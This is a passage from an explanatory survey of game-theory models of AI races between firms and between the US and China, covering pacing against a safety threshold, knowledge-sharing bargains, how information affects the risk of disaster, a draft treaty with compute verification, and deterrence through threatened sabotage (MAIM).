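The model also depends heavily on C being larger than D, meaning that steady development yields more than racing in the years before AGI. Abraham and colleagues don't specify these values. Racing might well yield less, since it duplicates work and causes accidents, but it might yield more, because it brings better products and weapons sooner. If D were 1.2 instead of 0.8, restraint would fail at p = 0.9, and a longer wait would make it harder to sustain, because each extra round of restraint would yield less than racing. If c were also raised to 3, restraint would hold at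 p = 0.5 but fail at p = 0.9, whereas a longer wait usually makes restraint easier to sustain.

Another simplification is that p stays the same whatever the countries do, so racing affects which country gets AGI but not when it arrives. In reality a race would probably bring AGI sooner, leaving less time for retaliation to hurt. Abraham and colleagues do acknowledge that the chance of AGI might rise as knowledge accumulates.

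### Racing and pacing against a safety threshold

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier", or advancing AI capability only as fast as safety work can keep up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use a model of two profit-maximising firms to study whether competing companies would ever do this without a government making them. They suggest in a footnote that the results might also apply to the United States and China, but they do not model governments.

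Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm exceeds it, both firms face a hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, that stays the same or rises as the gap between that firm's capability and the threshold widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

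A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together. Fudenberg and Koh focus on two strategy profiles. In the racing profile, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may pause to let safety or its rival catch up. Once the firms are level with each other and with the safety threshold, both advance at speed g.

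To compare the two plans, suppose the firms are level and on the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) with no risk. At a discount rate of r, each firm's future profits are worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times its current rate of profit. If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster could end them. A constant hazard h would reduce their value just as a higher discount rate would, to 1/(r − (α − β) + h) times the current rate of profit. The actual hazard may change over time, so Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant h that gives racing the same value.

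Pacing is at least as good as racing when the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the growth in profit that the firms give up by pacing.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples has α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9. Pacing is better because the lost growth, 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, is less than the hazard. The value of pacing is 1/2.5 = 0.4, and the value of racing is 1/2.9, or about 0.345.

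The units of time are arbitrary. If the discount rate is 10% a year, the effective hazard is about a 3% chance of disaster a year, and pacing is better than racing whenever the hazard is above about 1.7%. In this example, pacing is worth 12 times a firm's current annual profit and racing about 10.3 times.

### Why the racing equilibrium survives

Both firms in this example would prefer pacing, yet racing is an equilibrium. If the firms are tied and one slows down alone, it gives up profit without gaining safety, because its rival still pushes the frontier past the threshold.

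A firm that is slightly ahead can do a little better. Suppose it is on the threshold with a lead of 0.1. If it slows to speed g, there is no danger until its rival catches up, which takes 0.2 units of time. Racing from the start would be worth 0.345 to the leader. Slowing is worth about 0.37 if the rival starts pacing too once it catches up, but only 0.3396 if the rival keeps racing and the leader has to resume, having given up its lead for a short period of safety.

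Against a rival that always races, a leader slows down only if the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α, which is 1.0 here. This cutoff is higher than the one for mutual pacing because a firm that slows alone loses the benefit of its own growth, and its rival's growth doesn't slow to compensate. The two cutoffs create three regions.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Which profiles are equilibria |
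|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing only |

When the hazard is low, the firms are in something like the deadlock described earlier. Both prefer mutual racing to permanent mutual pacing, so the threat of a race deters neither. In the middle region, the firms can sustain permanent pacing with a grim trigger, which is a threat to race forever after any departure. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this works if the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff and pacing is worth at least as much as racing to both firms. In part of this region, the firms can do better still by taking turns to develop at speed.

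The middle region has a width of (1 − g)β, so it widens as each firm loses more from its rival's progress. This matters for states, which may care more than firms do about relative position. If β were 1.8 instead of 1, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, but the upper one would stay at 1.0. A more hostile rivalry would therefore make an agreement to pace worthwhile at a much lower level of danger, because racing together would bring little benefit, but the racing equilibrium would be just as stable. The model excludes rivalries in which β is larger than α, where equal progress leaves both sides worse off. Some officials may see the contest between the United States and China that way.

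Governments also have more to lose than firms. The firms in the model count a disaster only as the end of their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to society, as a government presumably would.

Faster progress on safety helps because firms give up less growth by pacing. If the hazard were a constant 0.9 above the threshold and g rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and the racing profile would no longer be an equilibrium. But when the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with the gap, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, so the racing equilibrium can persist even if safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

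Firms that follow the pacing profile will not necessarily pause, because they may start too far above the threshold. A pause would then mean giving up growth while still exposed to danger until safety catches up. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two level firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about 0.12 units of time, or just under four years at the 10% discount rate, and otherwise both would race.

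### When a firm can hide its progress

Firms usually have more capable models in their laboratories than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider a version in which a new capability stays hidden from rivals, and generates no profit or risk, until a fixed deployment lag has passed. A firm can race in secret during this lag. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm has a lead equal to the lag multiplied by 1 − g, which the rival can never close because both are now moving at full speed.

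The effect of the lag depends on the hazard. When the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing cannot last, however short the lag. When it is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can last at any lag, because even an undetected lead is not worth the danger. Between the cutoffs, provided the hazard never reaches the upper one, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is short enough. Joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag.

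In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, the formula allows a lag of up to about 0.6 units of time, or 18 years at the 10% discount rate. With a hazard of 0.55, just above the lower cutoff, the limit falls to about 15 months. Secrecy is therefore most damaging when restraint is only slightly better than racing. Profits here grow slowly for a technology like AI. If everything happened ten times as fast, the limits would be 22 months and about six weeks. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators track their internal models. To do the same, states would need some form of verification.

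Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), shows how much depends on what firms can see. It assumes that each firm sees immediately when the other stops developing, that a firm that stops can never restart, and that the danger comes only from development, so it disappears once both have stopped. Under these assumptions, racing forever is not an equilibrium if the danger eventually outweighs what a firm could gain by continuing alone. At that point either firm can end the race by stopping first, knowing that its rival will see this and prefer to stop as well.

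If news of a stop instead arrives after a random delay, the rival keeps developing until it hears, which reduces the stopped firm's profit and prolongs the danger for both. If the average delay is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster is certain. With a shorter delay, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium, but each firm would still prefer the other to stop first.

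In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm may also suspect that its rival is a type that will never stop. If suspicion is strong, every equilibrium leads to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria, and with high trust two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection at intermediate levels of trust can destroy an equilibrium in which both firms stop early, because it makes waiting for proof that the rival has stopped more attractive than stopping first. Only a further improvement in detection restores that equilibrium. For two governments that half trust each other, this would make a small increase in transparency worse than a large one or none at all.

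When monitoring is perfect, these results are more hopeful than those in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, partly because they rest on the assumption that stopping is permanent. A firm that can restart may use a rival's pause to catch up and then resume racing. Governments can almost always restart a programme, so the September model probably fits their position better.

### Sharing knowledge with the state behind

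A leading state could also reward a rival's restraint by offering something beyond its own restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a bargain in which the leader shares some of its technology and the state behind gives up the race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.

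In the model, two states build up knowledge of "basic AI", which gives them a small benefit in every period. Research costs money and produces discoveries at random. Any discovery might be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race, with permanent benefits for the winner and permanent harm to the loser. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states.

Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it shares one older piece of knowledge with the other state, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the other state resumes research, both return to what they would do without an agreement, which is usually to race. The leader becomes certain that it will reach transformative AI first, and the other state gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research. Both also face fewer accidents because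 only one is experimenting.

Whether both states accept the bargain depends on the gap between them. If basic AI is not very valuable, a large gap can prevent a race even without a bargain, because the state behind gives up. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. If basic AI is valuable enough, the state behind will keep doing research however far back it is, and there can be a "Goldilocks effect", where the bargain holds only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, a state that trails by one discovery would rather race, because it has a good chance of overtaking. If it trails by three or more, the leader sees so little threat that it refuses to share. Both states keep the bargain only when the gap is two.

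Raising the stakes can make the bargain easier, whereas increasing the first-mover advantage in the RAND model has the opposite effect. In the same example, the loser of the race suffers a penalty of 4 per period. When Stafford and Trager reduce this to 1, the trailing state becomes willing to accept the bargain whatever the gap between the two states, but the leader is never willing to share, because losing is no longer bad enough. High stakes therefore help by giving the leader a reason to share in return for safety from being overtaken. They help only up to a point, because they also make the trailing state less willing to give up.

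Stafford and Trager compare sharing with a simpler bargain in which the leader pays its rival to stay out. Sharing works in some cases where payments fail, though in others only payments work. Payments can fail because a state that accepts money and does no research falls further behind each year, until it is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. The lagging state can foresee this, so it has reason to start racing before then, which gives the leader reason to stop paying even earlier. Sharing avoids this problem because it keeps the lagging state close enough to retaliate.

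Some bargains can also hold without perfect monitoring. In one extension of the model, the lagging state can do research in secret. It may still choose not to if transformative AI is probably a long way off, or if accidents are likely or would be very damaging. In another, the lagging state cannot see what the leader discovers, so the leader promises to share one piece of knowledge at regular intervals. This also works for some parameter values, but a run of bad luck could leave an honest leader with nothing to share, and its partner could not tell this from cheating. Only one side can hide its work in each extension, so neither shows what would happen if both did.

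The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the historical case. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted an agreement that only stopped the spread of weapons. States without them, including several that were close to being able to build them, objected to giving up that option for nothing in return, so the final treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 of a large increase in the number of nuclear-armed states within a decade, but only nine states have nuclear weapons today.

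Historians disagree about how far the treaty was a trade. Stafford and Trager cite Dane Swango, who argues that the United States was not committed to helping states that gave up weapons and that it also helped some states outside the treaty. They also cite studies suggesting that civilian nuclear assistance makes a state more likely to pursue a bomb. Even if the treaty was a trade, it was mostly between great powers and weaker states, some of which were also protected by an ally's nuclear weapons.

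The United States and China are much closer to being equals, and the bargain would require one of them to agree to come second in a race that both governments describe as decisive. The Chinese government aims to lead the world in AI, so it would presumably want a very large reward for coming second. The United States would also have to supply the technology that keeps China close behind, though many American officials want to widen the gap. The bargain is easier to imagine if it covers a narrower area, such as one dangerous type of system, and offers help with safer uses in return. Stafford and Trager suggest interpreting the knowledge in their model as knowledge of one domain of AI.

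### What drives the different answers

In all of these models, retaliation works only if both states prefer lasting restraint to the race that would follow its collapse. In all of them, more danger also generally makes restraint easier to sustain, and a race can remain an equilibrium even when a better one is available.

The models differ most in how they treat the end of the race. Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI ends the game, so there must usually be enough rounds left for punishment to matter. Stafford and Trager's Goldilocks bargain similarly requires a low chance that any particular discovery will be transformative. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* has no fixed end, and only disaster stops the firms' profits. A firm that cheats can build a lead but can never win outright, so its rival has time to respond. If a decisive breakthrough were close, the conditions for pacing would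 probably be stricter than Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs.

The models also differ on who can hold back. In the RAND model, the two countries are identical, and either can break the agreement. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader can slow down and let its rival catch up before both start pacing. In *The IAEA Solution*, the leader shares knowledge to protect its lead, so the gap has to remain. A policy of letting China draw level could therefore encourage restraint in one model and destroy the bargain in another. Which model to use depends on whether the race ends in a single victory, and nobody knows whether it will.

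All these models assume that players calculate correctly, but people may respond to a race in other ways. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it, so nobody knew which round would be the last. Unsafe choices paid more immediately but raised a player's risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

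Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful. They found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups, and players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. Looking through the data afterwards, they found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest statistical model. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks, though the evidence for this was weaker.

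These patterns suggest that people do retaliate, which makes the threat behind grim trigger believable, but also that a race can sustain itself once it starts. A new experiment is needed to confirm them, since the researchers found them only after their original predictions had failed. The volunteers also risked only their own earnings, and one player's unsafe choices could not cause a disaster for both, so the experiment is a better test of how people respond to a rival's speed than of whether a shared danger would restrain them.

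## What each side can see and check

Retaliation can sustain restraint only if each state finds out what the other is doing, but more information may not always make a race safer. Research on ordinary arms races mostly shows that better information about a rival's strength tends to reduce the risk of war. Sarah Kreps reasons similarly about AI in her chapter of the RAND collection. She thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which governments have to guess how far their rivals have got, and that a faster race might be safer if it were also more open. In an early model of an AI race, however, competitors who know more about one another are often more likely to cause a disaster.

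### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. In the two-team version, each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the higher score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster.

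A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if its rival wins safely, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. Dropping every precaution helps a team as much as a gain in capability equal to a quarter of the full range if μ is 4, or the whole range if μ is 1.

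The table gives the chance of disaster for two sets of numbers, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What each team knows | μ = 4, e = 1 | μ = 1, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 8% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 23% | 42% |

Total ignorance is always the safest of the three, because a team that does not know whether it is ahead or behind cannot tell whether cutting corners would help. Ignorance does not always remove the danger, and the risk is still 50% when μ and e are both 1.

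In the first column, a team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak, so a disaster requires two weak teams. If both capabilities are public, two strong teams will also take risks when their capabilities are close, and close contests are more common than contests between two weak teams. In the second column, making capabilities public reduces the risk. Skill counts for so little there that a team that knows only its own capability always takes some risks, while a team that can see it has a large enough lead doesn't need to.

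In this model the competitor with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck in a race between two states for a powerful military technology. It adds a quantity, m, for how decisive a small lead is. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 55% of the time if m is 2, 65% of the time if m is 6, and almost always if m is 50.

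Publishing both states' capabilities has two effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety sharply. In one example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, with strong enmity, the first effect is larger when m is below about 6, so openness is safer than each state knowing only its own capability. Above that, openness is more dangerous. They conclude that openness helps early in a line of research, when luck matters most, and can do harm near the end. They also warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could make states cut corners on safety by convincing them that a small lead will be decisive.

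The paper illustrates the model with Cold War history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States had no good way to check, believed it was behind and built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A public demonstration could also start a race. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, led President Eisenhower to speed up an American programme he had not treated as urgent. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to do the same.

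Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to match the model's predictions, so the cases show how the model might apply but do not test it. The missile race was mainly about numbers of weapons, not the safety of a new technology. South Africa's rivals might have stayed out of a race even if they had known everything.

### Seeing strength and seeing conduct

In both models, each competitor chooses its safety level once, without seeing the other's choice, and cannot make promises about it. The cases differ only in what the competitors know about capability. None includes verification, which would show a state whether its rival was keeping an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues say in a footnote that secrecy about capability can interfere with building trust and make agreements harder to reach.

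The formulas of Emery-Xu and colleagues can show how much verification might matter. Suppose enmity is 0.9, m is 6, and two states know they are equally capable. Each then chooses a safety level of 0.37, so the chance of disaster is 63% and each state's expected payoff is 0.20. If both chose full safety, each state's expected payoff would be 0.55.

A promise alone would not get both states to full safety, because they face a prisoner's dilemma. A state that promised full safety but secretly chose 0.8 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 77% and its payoff to 0.64, leaving its honest rival with 0.29. If each could see the other's safety level in time to match it, cheating would be pointless, because both would end up at 0.8 with a payoff of only 0.44 each. Learning that they are equal is therefore very bad for two states that cannot check on each other, but much less so if they can.

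Models in which information is dangerous mostly concern information about strength, while those in which it helps mostly concern information about conduct. This difference explains much of why their results seem to conflict. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms could often keep pacing only if hidden progress came to light quickly enough. But information about strength can make a race safer when luck matters a lot. It can also help two states reach the sharing bargain proposed by Stafford and Trager, which can depend on the size of the gap between them. Slightly better information about conduct can also do harm, as in *Racing to Ruin*, where it encouraged each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

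In practice, information about a state's compliance is also hard to separate from information about its strength. An inspector who counts a country's chips to check that it is within a limit also learns how strong the country is. If the agreement later collapsed, both states would resume racing with a much better idea of how close they were. The best checks would therefore show whether a state was complying and reveal as little else as possible.

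### A draft agreement with checks

The most detailed proposal considered here comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence until it can be made safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist. Their thresholds are best guesses, and the estimates below of what monitors could detect also come from their 2025 paper.

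The main limit is on the total number of calculations, or operations, that a developer uses to train a model.

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

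The upper limit is low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about three times as many operations as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they limit operations because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They also set a stricter limit of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models.

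Enforcing these limits would take several kinds of monitoring.

| Method | What it reveals | What it misses | Intrusiveness | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip production | How many new AI chips there are and where they go | Chips sold before tracking began | Moderate: access to factories and sales records | Company records and export controls, but no joint system |
| Watching power use and buildings | The location of large data centres | Small sites, and what the chips are doing | Low: much of it works from outside | Yes, through national intelligence agencies |
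| Monitoring training runs | Whether chips are training a model, and on what scale | Better algorithms and misuse of finished models | Moderate to very high | Only in part |
| Tracking research staff | Signs of banned research | Unknown researchers and private work | Very high for the people concerned | Precedents in other fields |
| On-site inspections | Whether a site matches its declaration | Sites nobody suspects | High | For nuclear and chemical facilities |
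| Whistleblowers | Secret projects known to insiders | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid | Low for the state, but risky for the insider | No joint US-Chinese channel |

### Finding the chips

The supply chain for AI chips is unusually narrow. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Two or three companies make most of the specialised memory. Monitors at a few factories could therefore track new chips from production to installation, and a state would struggle to build a second supply chain in secret. Taiwan would need a special arrangement, perhaps like the one under which it accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

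Tracking new chips does not cover the many already in use. The draft therefore gives each country 120 days to find and register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. These clusters would have to be in declared facilities, though private companies could still own them. Countries would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

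Larger computing clusters are harder for a country to hide. Scher and colleagues think data centres equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips are hard to conceal and that intelligence agencies could probably find those equivalent to 10,000. They are unsure about clusters equivalent to 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

They calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations, while 1,000 would take only 12 days. Monitors might not find a cluster of 1,000, so it could break the limit well before the next update to the register. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect AI to be dangerous, and a run a hundred times larger would take the same cluster over three years. This leaves a safety margin, but its size depends on current algorithms.

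A government can use sales records, reporting laws and police investigations to find smaller clusters of chips. These methods work well against a company hiding chips from its government, but they are of little use if the government itself is running the secret project. The other state would then have to rely on its own intelligence, inspections and informants.

### Checking what the chips and researchers do

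A known data centre might be training a new model or running an existing one. Inspectors can look for signs of which it is doing in its power use, heat and network traffic, and can repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results match. With 2025 methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than running an existing model does. Connecting the chips with slow cables can therefore make training impractical, without inspectors having to read any code.

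The coalition would need far more access to medium-sized training runs. Its staff would see all the code, have supervised access to the data and be able to request copies of the model during and after training. Monitors built into the chips might reduce the need for inspectors, but secure ones were years away when Scher and colleagues wrote. If existing methods could not provide enough assurance, operators would have to switch the chips off.

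It is harder to check that existing AI models are not doing dangerous work. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think these models were obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption looks weaker now that AI systems help build better AI.

Better algorithms are another problem for any limit on computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project that once needed 10,000 chips would need about 370 after three years. Intelligence agencies could probably find a project of the original size, but they might well miss the smaller one.

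For this reason the draft also restricts research, including work on more efficient training, better AI chips and alternatives to machine learning. Leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and an idea leaves much less evidence than a data centre. Governments would also have to watch people who had done nothing wrong. A gentler precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which helped former Soviet weapons scientists find peaceful work.

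### Acting on suspicion

No single method would catch every violation. A state that wanted to cheat would presumably keep its project small, use chips outside the official count and tell few people. But a project large enough to matter might still leave traces in several places. For example, a whistleblower's report might match an unexplained purchase and justify an inspection. The draft would protect whistleblowers, and its commentary suggests offering them asylum and money.

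Much of the equipment is familiar from nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor nuclear facilities. The main thing missing for AI verification is the two governments' consent. The draft puts an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, in charge of approving "challenge" inspections of suspected sites. It also requires consensus for the Council's active decisions. If that rule applied to challenge inspections, either government could block an inspection of its own sites.

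The first penalties for a violation would be diplomatic pressure, sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, coalition members could disrupt the project by other means. Declared facilities would be easier to attack, which Scher and colleagues consider an advantage because fear of an attack might discourage cheating. But a government that distrusted the agreement might see the register of these facilities as a list of targets.

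Verification also cannot stop a state from openly leaving the agreement. Because the draft lets countries keep their chips, a country that withdrew could start training quite soon. Destroying the chips would give other countries far more time to respond, but Scher and colleagues do not think the extra time clearly justifies losing the benefits of existing AI.

### The arms-control dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe doubt that monitoring of this kind could work even if relations were good. They argue that states accepted nuclear inspections partly because nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses, so an inspector at a power station learns little about the country's conventional forces. AI's civilian and military uses are so closely intertwined that inspectors would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using them. Vaynman and Volpe say this puts AI in a "dead zone" for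 arms control, where any monitoring thorough enough to verify an agreement would reveal more than states would accept.

This objection is strong against limits on how states use AI, since an inspector would have to work out what a system was for. It is weaker against a limit on training, which applies to civilian and military models alike. An inspector measuring the scale of a training run does not need to know its purpose, and people can count the chips because they are physical objects.

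Monitoring could still expose sensitive information, because the draft covers data centres belonging to armies and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues suggest more automated checks and less physical access at these sites, but admit that other participants might see this as unfair. It would also make monitoring lightest at some of the sites where a rival would most suspect a secret project.

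A strict agreement could be easier to verify than a moderate one. To check a halt, inspectors can confirm that chips are off, or that their connections are too slow for training, without learning much about a country's AI. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent. It let inspectors stay outside former missile factories and weigh, and sometimes X-ray, the vehicles that left. An agreement to pace AI development would permit frontier training, so inspectors might have to judge how capable the newest models were and whether safety work was keeping up. Governments would probably find pacing easier to accept than a halt, but checking it could expose their most valuable secrets and show two close rivals exactly how small the gap between them was.

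### A cartel instead of a treaty

Vaynman and Volpe would use their cartel of states and companies to keep military AI recognisable, rather than to control AI itself. The cartel could require military systems to carry digital watermarks, run on special hardware or use isolated networks. Members could deny advanced military AI to countries that refused to follow the rules.

Government policy has made similar technologies distinguishable before. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had moved missiles into hardened underground silos to protect them, while space rockets stayed above ground. Outsiders could then tell the two apart, although neither government had made the change for that reason.

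Vaynman and Volpe cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for companies joining. American chemical companies had reason to support it because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

A watermark is useful only if the owner of a military system wants others to recognise it. A state with a secret weapon could leave the watermark out, and finding the weapon would require the kind of audit that Vaynman and Volpe expect states to refuse. They acknowledge in a footnote that their cartel can work only if cheating brings no large or lasting advantage, AGI does not let the first state to build it eliminate its adversaries, and the rules do not expose damaging corporate secrets.

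The cartel is therefore best suited to a rivalry that could tolerate a little undetected cheating. It might help states agree on limits for particular weapons, but it would not restrict how capable AI became, so a company could still lose control of a civilian system that followed every rule. Scher and colleagues assume that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. If they are right, almost any undetected cheating would be too dangerous, which is why their draft agreement extends to the whereabouts of individual researchers.

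## Whether the threat of sabotage leads to agreement

Scher and colleagues would allow force only as a last resort, against a government that had broken a treaty. Others think the threat of force could restrain both sides without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which a state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project. The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which a superpower that attacked could expect the other to destroy it in return.

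### How the threat is meant to work

Each state threatens to sabotage the other's AI projects before they produce superintelligence. According to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, a rival that built superintelligence and kept control of it could dominate everyone else, and if the rival lost control, the system itself could threaten other countries' survival. A government would therefore have reason to disable the project without waiting to learn whether its rival could control the system.

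*Superintelligence Strategy* covers a range of attacks, from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical damage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar range, which escalates from cyberattacks and poisoning models (secretly corrupting what they learn) to destroying data centres or chip supply chains as a last resort.

Whether the threat deters a bid for dominance depends on how likely the rival is to stop the bid. Suppose a state values dominance at 10, a failed bid at −4 and holding back at 0. The bid is then worthwhile unless the rival has at least a 71% chance of stopping it. To stop it, the rival has to notice it in time, be willing to act and succeed. If each of these is 90% likely and they are independent, the chance of stopping the bid is 73%, which is just enough to deter it. If each is 80% likely, the chance is only 51%, which is too low.

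If the threat of sabotage works, both states slow down, because each avoids projects that might provoke the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum contrast this with a race, in which each side tries to slow its rival while speeding up its own work.

The threat could also give the two governments something to negotiate about, because neither would want the other to attack an ordinary data centre by mistake. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want states to find ways of telling dangerous projects from acceptable ones, and they recommend communication and verification between rivals. They also suggest building data centres far from cities so that an attack would not kill civilians. If two governments agreed which projects were intolerable and how to check for them, they would already have agreed on most of the terms of a treaty limiting AI.

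Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. RAND's Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, sees little sign of this. He says American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Secret plans for sabotage may exist, but they cannot deter a rival that does not know about them.

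### Seeing a project and stopping it

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, accepts the logic of MAIM but doubts that either state could see enough to act on it. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to watch, but a better algorithm can matter as much and be invisible from outside. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors, and it surprised senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

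Progress could also be faster than intelligence agencies can follow, and the work is spread across many companies and sites. According to the commentary, at least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, and their security is so lax that China may find it easier to track its rival's progress, although Chinese companies reveal a good deal by publishing their models. Each government could spread false information to make its own progress look slower.

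The information a spy gathers about how close a rival is to superintelligence may also help the spy's own country build it. A government that discovers a foreign agent in one of its laboratories cannot easily tell whether the agent came to monitor the project, steal from it or prepare to sabotage it.

Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a country has 21 large AI projects and only one is a bid for dominance. If its rival's analysts raise the alarm over the real bid 90% of the time and over each harmless project 10% of the time, they will on average raise 0.9 correct alarms and 2 false ones. A project that triggers an alarm has only a 31% chance of being the real bid.

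The government's response to that alarm depends on how much harm it would suffer as a result of attacking. Suppose it would lose 10 units if the rival became dominant, 1 unit from retaliation after a covert cyberattack, and 8 units from retaliation after a missile strike. Suppose also that either attack would certainly stop the project. The cyberattack is then worthwhile if the government is more than 10% sure that the project is a real bid for dominance, but the missile strike requires more than 80%. An alarm that is right 31% of the time therefore justifies the cyberattack but not the missile strike. If the government attacked after every such alarm, more than two-thirds of its attacks would hit harmless projects.

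*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* replies in part that states can improve both their monitoring and their ability to sabotage. The largest data centres are also hard to hide, as the previous section explained. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest AI-assisted verification for a future in which smaller, more scattered projects become dangerous. AI Frontiers objects that such tools may arrive only after progress has passed the critical point.

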